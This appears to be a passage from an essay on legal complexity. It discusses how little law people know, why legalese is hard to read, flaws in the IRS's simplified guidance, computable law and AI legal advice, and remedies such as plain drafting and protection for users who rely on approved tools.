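Courts also seldom ask whether a particular defendant knew the law. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a woman who had not known that Los Angeles required people with felony convictions to register. But Low and Wood (2014), in *Lambert Revisited*, quote the criminal law scholar William Stuntz as saying that this principle "has never taken off". Tax crimes are a partial exception. In 1991, partly because tax law is so complex, the Court held that people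 who sincerely misunderstand their tax duties have not "wilfully" broken them. This can keep them out of prison, but they still owe the tax.

### How little law people know now

The public was already poorly informed about the law before AI. In 1996 the law professor Pauline Kim approached 398 people claiming unemployment benefits at government offices in and around St. Louis, Missouri. Of these, 337 filled in a form on which they judged whether each of several firings was legal. Most American workers are employed "at will", which means an employer can fire them for any reason the law does not specifically forbid, or for no reason.

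Most of the job seekers surveyed wrongly thought the law protected them from arbitrary firing. Kim (1999), in *Norms, learning, and law*, found very similar answers in New York and California. These were not random samples of workers, but job seekers have more reason than most people to know this rule. Kim (1997), in *Bargaining with Imperfect Information*, argues that workers who think they already have job security will not bargain for it.

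Employment at will is one of the simplest rules in American law, so intricacy cannot explain why people got it wrong. They seem to have assumed that the law matched their own idea of fairness. *Ex Ante Function of the Criminal Law* (Darley, Robinson and Carlsmith, 2001) reports a similar result from a survey of 203 residents of four states, each with an unusual criminal law. The residents described their state's law much as people elsewhere described the more common version, and their guesses tended to follow their own views of what ought to be a crime. *Do People Know the Law?* (2021), a review of research on employment, family, criminal, education and health law, concludes that ignorance of the law is common among professionals as well as laypeople, though some groups know some laws better than others.

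People can guess the law well enough when it matches common morality. They know without reading a statute that they may not rob a shop. But nobody could guess that a deduction for car loan interest starts to shrink at an income of $100,000, or that a lead test is compulsory for 201 mugs but not for 200. As law becomes more intricate, more of it depends on numbers and exceptions that people cannot work out from moral intuition.

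### Why legal text is hard to read

Some of the difficulty comes from the way lawyers write. A common cause is centre-embedding, which means putting one clause in the middle of another. An invented example is "A drum in which a garage keeps used solvent, meaning any liquid listed in section 12 that the garage has used for cleaning, must have a seal." When readers reach "must have a seal", they have to remember that the sentence began with a drum. A plainer version is: "A garage must seal any drum of used solvent. 'Used solvent' means any liquid listed in section 12 that the garage has used for cleaning."

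Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2022), in *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language*, found that contracts contain far more embedded clauses, rare words and passive verbs than other kinds of English. In two experiments with 184 people, these features made contracts harder to understand and remember. A second study gave the same tasks to more than 100 lawyers. MIT News' *Even lawyers don’t like legalese* gives these approximate results:

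| Share of the content recalled | Legal style | Plain English |
|---|---|---|
| Non-lawyers | 38% | 45–50% |
| Lawyers | 45% | Over 50% |

Lawyers also rated the plain versions as better written and equally enforceable, yet they keep writing legalese. One explanation is that they start with a simple draft and insert conditions later. Another is that people use a special style to show that a text has authority, as they use rhyme for magic spells.

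In 2024 Martínez and colleagues tested both explanations on non-lawyers. They asked 200 Americans to write laws against crimes such as arson and drunk driving, and stories about people committing those crimes. About 48 percent of the sentences in the laws had embedded clauses, compared with 6 percent in the stories. Having to add details to an earlier draft made no significant difference.

Stories and laws differ in content as well as authority, so a second experiment with 80 people used a closer comparison. Participants wrote either a law or a tour guide's explanation of the same law for foreign visitors. Embedded clauses appeared in 55 percent of sentences in the laws and 26 percent in the explanations. This supports the idea that people think law should sound a certain way. It does not rule out the drafting explanation for real statutes, because participants revised their text once, while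 legislators may amend a statute dozens of times over several decades.

Martínez and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could write more simply without losing any content. A language model could rewrite the solvent rule this way in seconds, which would help its readers. But the plainer version would contain the same conditions, and the garage owner would still have to look up section 12. Even in plain English, non-lawyers recalled no more than half of what they had just read. Better writing would help most with short, badly written laws, and much less with a law that has hundreds of exceptions.

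### When the explanation is simpler than the law

Most people learn the law from somebody's explanation of it. Only about 4 percent of American taxpayers prepare their returns without software or a paid preparer, according to Blank and Osofsky's *The Inequity of Informal Guidance*. Software and preparers often rely on the IRS's own leaflets and web pages, which can be easier to read than the tax code because they leave things out. In *Simplexity*, Blank and Osofsky (2025) use the title word to mean official explanations that make the law sound simple without mentioning or reducing its complexity.

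The IRS's online Interactive Tax Assistant gives reliable answers to some tax questions but not others. A married couple who earned $30,000 in 2020 could answer a few questions and correctly learn that they had to file a return, because the threshold was $24,800. But the assistant also told people that they could deduct the cost of artificial teeth and of removing lead paint as medical expenses, when in many cases the tax code, the regulations and court decisions lead to a different answer.

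People who rely on an official explanation of the law can lose money if it is wrong. In 2020, the IRS website told people who had received pandemic relief payments on behalf of dead relatives to return them. Nina Olson, a former National Taxpayer Advocate, argued that the statute allowed payments to people who had qualified in 2018 or 2019 and then died. The IRS had read the same wording that way in 2008. Within six months, people returned nearly 60,000 payments worth more than $72 million. Some may have felt that they should not keep the money even if the law allowed it, but many appear to have simply followed the instruction.

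Taxpayers can also lose when the guidance is too generous, because the IRS is not bound by what its website says and can demand the tax later. A taxpayer who relied on the website has little protection against a penalty, while one who paid a lawyer for a written opinion can use the opinion as a defence. Blank and Osofsky therefore describe two tiers of law, a binding one that few people can read and a readable one that does not bind the government.

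People without money sometimes win in court. Prisoners successfully sued in 2020 after the IRS declared them ineligible for the relief payments. But they all had the same legal problem, which let them sue as a group, and they had free help from a prominent public interest organisation and a law firm. Most taxpayers who get a doubtful answer from a website have neither advantage.

Language models could do better than these tools. The government programs use people's answers to select prewritten text, as Lawsky explains in *The Automated Legal Guidance Effect*. A language model can ask follow-up questions and mention an exception that matters only to one user. It can also invent an exception, and the user may have no way to tell. In *Objection Overruled!* (2025), Schneiders and colleagues reported three experiments with 288 people. Participants who did not know who had written a piece of legal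 advice were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's. The experiments did not measure whether following the advice would have served them well.

### A policeman in the back seat

The Stanford computer scientist Genesereth (2021), in *The Legacy of Hammurabi*, makes the optimistic case that people don't need to remember the law if they can get it when they need it. He compares this to driving with a friendly policeman in the back seat, who mentions the speed limit, points out one-way streets and knows where parking is legal. In another example, a walker in Massachusetts photographs a flower. One app identifies it as an orchid, and another warns her not to pick it.

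Genesereth thinks complexity is useful because it lets the law treat different cases differently, but harmful because people cannot understand the result. He argues that software can remove the harm and keep the benefit. This is close to what happens in Kaplow's model when the cost of learning the law falls. Many people would also be better informed than they are now, since a worker who asked a good AI system about being fired would probably get a better answer than most of Kim's respondents gave.

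His preferred software can also show each step that led to an answer, because it stores rules as statements in formal logic. A prototype for checking building plans can report that it rejected a design because of the shadow the building would cast. It can then show the actual shadow line, the permitted one and how it calculated both. A homeowner could find a wrong measurement and correct it. A language model can write an equally clear explanation, but that explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer.

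Genesereth accepts that this works poorly when it is unclear what a word covers. "No vehicles in the park", for example, might or might not cover a skateboard, a pram or a low-flying helicopter. He compares computable law to Newton's physics, which is not exactly right but is good enough for nearly everything people do. He would leave the remaining cases to judges.

Law on demand also requires someone to notice that there is a legal question. A chatbot usually waits to be asked, unlike the policeman in the back seat. Kim's workers were confident in their mistaken beliefs about job security, so most of them would have had no reason to ask about it before accepting a job. A tool that gave unprompted advice would need to monitor what its users were doing, so they would have to give up some privacy to learn the law.

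### What a correct answer leaves out

The walker can obey the warning about the orchid without knowing the reason for it. To judge whether the ban is sensible, she would need to know what it protects and why she could pick the same flower across the state line. Fuller wanted laws to be public partly so that people could criticise them. People may get correct answers about what to do and still be unable to judge the law as voters. Tax software can similarly hide how a phase-out raises someone's tax rate.

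A voter could ask an AI who would gain from a bill, and a newspaper could have one apply the bill to a thousand invented households and publish the results. This might tell the public more than the text of a bill does now, since few voters read it. But people would get answers only to the questions they thought to ask. If models gave different answers about what a bill would do, voters could disagree about the facts and have no readable text to settle the matter.

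Contesting a decision is hard for similar reasons. Suppose software refuses a woman's claim for a childcare benefit after applying 300 conditions. To appeal, she has to find the condition she supposedly failed and show that the software was wrong about either the law or her circumstances. A second AI system could help her search. But if its answer differs from the first system's, she cannot tell which is right, and an official who has only ever seen the software's answers may not be able to tell either.

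Legislators may not understand what they are voting on either. A former drafter of federal tax legislation told researchers that how the tax code looked to a lay person had not seemed to matter much. Most members of Congress are lay people in this sense, so they rely on summaries, which can leave out as much as the IRS's web pages do. Congress passed the first pandemic relief payments in a hurry, and the law's text left room for dispute over whether dead people and prisoners could receive them. Later laws had explicit rules about people who had died. If staff had tested the first bill on a few hundred invented families, they might have found the gap before the vote.

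### Those without good AI

If lawmakers make law more intricate because most people have AI, those without it will be worse off than they were before. Suppose a benefit claim takes two hours by hand, and AI cuts this to a tenth. The agency then makes the form five times as detailed (all figures are invented):

| | By hand | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Original form | 2 hours | 12 minutes |
| Form with five times the detail | 10 hours | 1 hour |

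If 90 percent of claimants use AI, the average claim on the new form takes 1.9 hours, slightly less than the two hours everyone needed before AI. But the 10 percent without AI now need 10 hours each, and many of them would presumably give up. An agency that looked only at the average would conclude that the burden had not grown, so it would need to count people without AI separately to notice the problem.

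But access to law is already very unequal. Blank and Osofsky put the usual price of a tax lawyer at $200 to $400 an hour, which is worth paying only for people with a lot of tax at stake. An AI system that costs a few dollars, or nothing, could give everyone else their first real access to the tax code itself. Differences between AI systems may also matter less than the difference between having a lawyer and not having one. In Vals AI's test on business tax questions, one of the cheapest models was only moderately less accurate than the best one and cost about a fortieth as much.

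Whether AI narrows or widens the gap therefore depends largely on how lawmakers respond. If the original form stayed in place, AI would save time for people who have it without harming the others, who would be worse off only if lawmakers added detail.

### Plain wording, a readable core and protection for users

An obvious remedy is to require plain language. The Plain Writing Act of 2010 does this for American agencies' documents, but *Plain Language Prospects in American Public Law* (Jones, 2013) points out that the United States has no such policy for drafting federal statutes. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Legal Complexity* (Martínez, 2024) compared every law that Congress passed from 1951 to 2022 with other writing from the same years, and found that the laws had remained much harder to read. This shows that general encouragement has not worked, but not that a binding duty would fail.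 *Validating Readability and Complexity Metrics* (Alschner) collects laws from five common-law jurisdictions as they stood before and after specialists rewrote them in plain language.

Simplifying explanations of the law without simplifying the law itself can backfire. Blank and Osofsky argue that the Plain Writing Act helped create the second tier of law they describe, because it gave people readable guidance but left the binding text unchanged. They want guidance to be dated, to warn readers when the law is unsettled and to explain later changes. These measures would help people see when they need more advice, but would not provide it.

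Lawmakers could instead separate what people need to understand from what a machine can calculate. Blank and Osofsky suggest clear thresholds for questions that ordinary taxpayers face, such as when a hobby becomes a business. For benefits with long calculations, such as the tax credit for low-paid workers, they would consider drafting the statute more formally so that computers can apply it accurately. They accept that this could make the text look even less readable. Ohm's call for rules that people can explain is compatible with such drafting only if the law also has a core written in ordinary language.

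A short core could mislead people as badly as a simplified web page. One option is to guarantee that the machine-readable detail can improve a person's position but never worsen it. This would reduce the disadvantage of having no AI, but not remove it. On the foggy road in the earlier example, driving at 40 mph or below might always be legal under the core, while the dashboard could allow 60 on a clear day. A driver without a dashboard would know how to stay within the limit, but she would often have to drive more slowly than drivers who have one, because the core has to be safe in the worst conditions it covers.

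The other remedy is to protect people who rely on approved tools. Suppose an official tool wrongly tells a taxpayer that she can deduct $4,000. Her tax rate is 22 percent, so she pays $880 too little, and the usual 20 percent penalty would add $176:

| Protection | What she owes when the IRS finds the error (before interest) |
|---|---|
| None | $1,056 |
| Against penalties only | $880 |
| Full | $0 |

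If she is protected from penalties, she owes what she would have owed with correct advice. That seems fair unless the advice changed what she did. If she paid for an expensive treatment because of the tool's advice that it was deductible, she still loses the $880 she was counting on. In 2021 the IRS began to accept taxpayers' reliance on some of its published answers about new tax laws as a defence against penalties, but it did not agree to be bound by those answers.

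Blank and Osofsky would go further and bind the IRS to guidance it publishes for everyone, unless that guidance conflicts with the formal law. They would not extend this to interactive tools, where the answer depends on what the user enters, because someone could claim that ordinary equipment was medical to get a favourable answer. The tools also did not ask follow-up questions, so they could give wrong answers to honest users who left something out. Blank and Osofsky would protect reasonable users of these tools only from penalties.

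AI weakens part of this argument, because a language model can prompt users for missing facts and record what they say. A government could test a tool, approve it for particular laws, and offer full protection to users who answered its questions honestly. It would have to make an approved tool free, or the protection would go mainly to people who could already afford advice. Officials might respond by approving very few tools, just as critics fear that the IRS would publish less if its website were binding.

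Full protection would also move the cost of mistakes from the taxpayer to the treasury. At present, when a legislature adds a confusing exception, individuals pay if they or their software get it wrong. If the government had to honour the tool's answers, each error in a taxpayer's favour would reduce its revenue, and its accounts would show which provisions caused the most errors.
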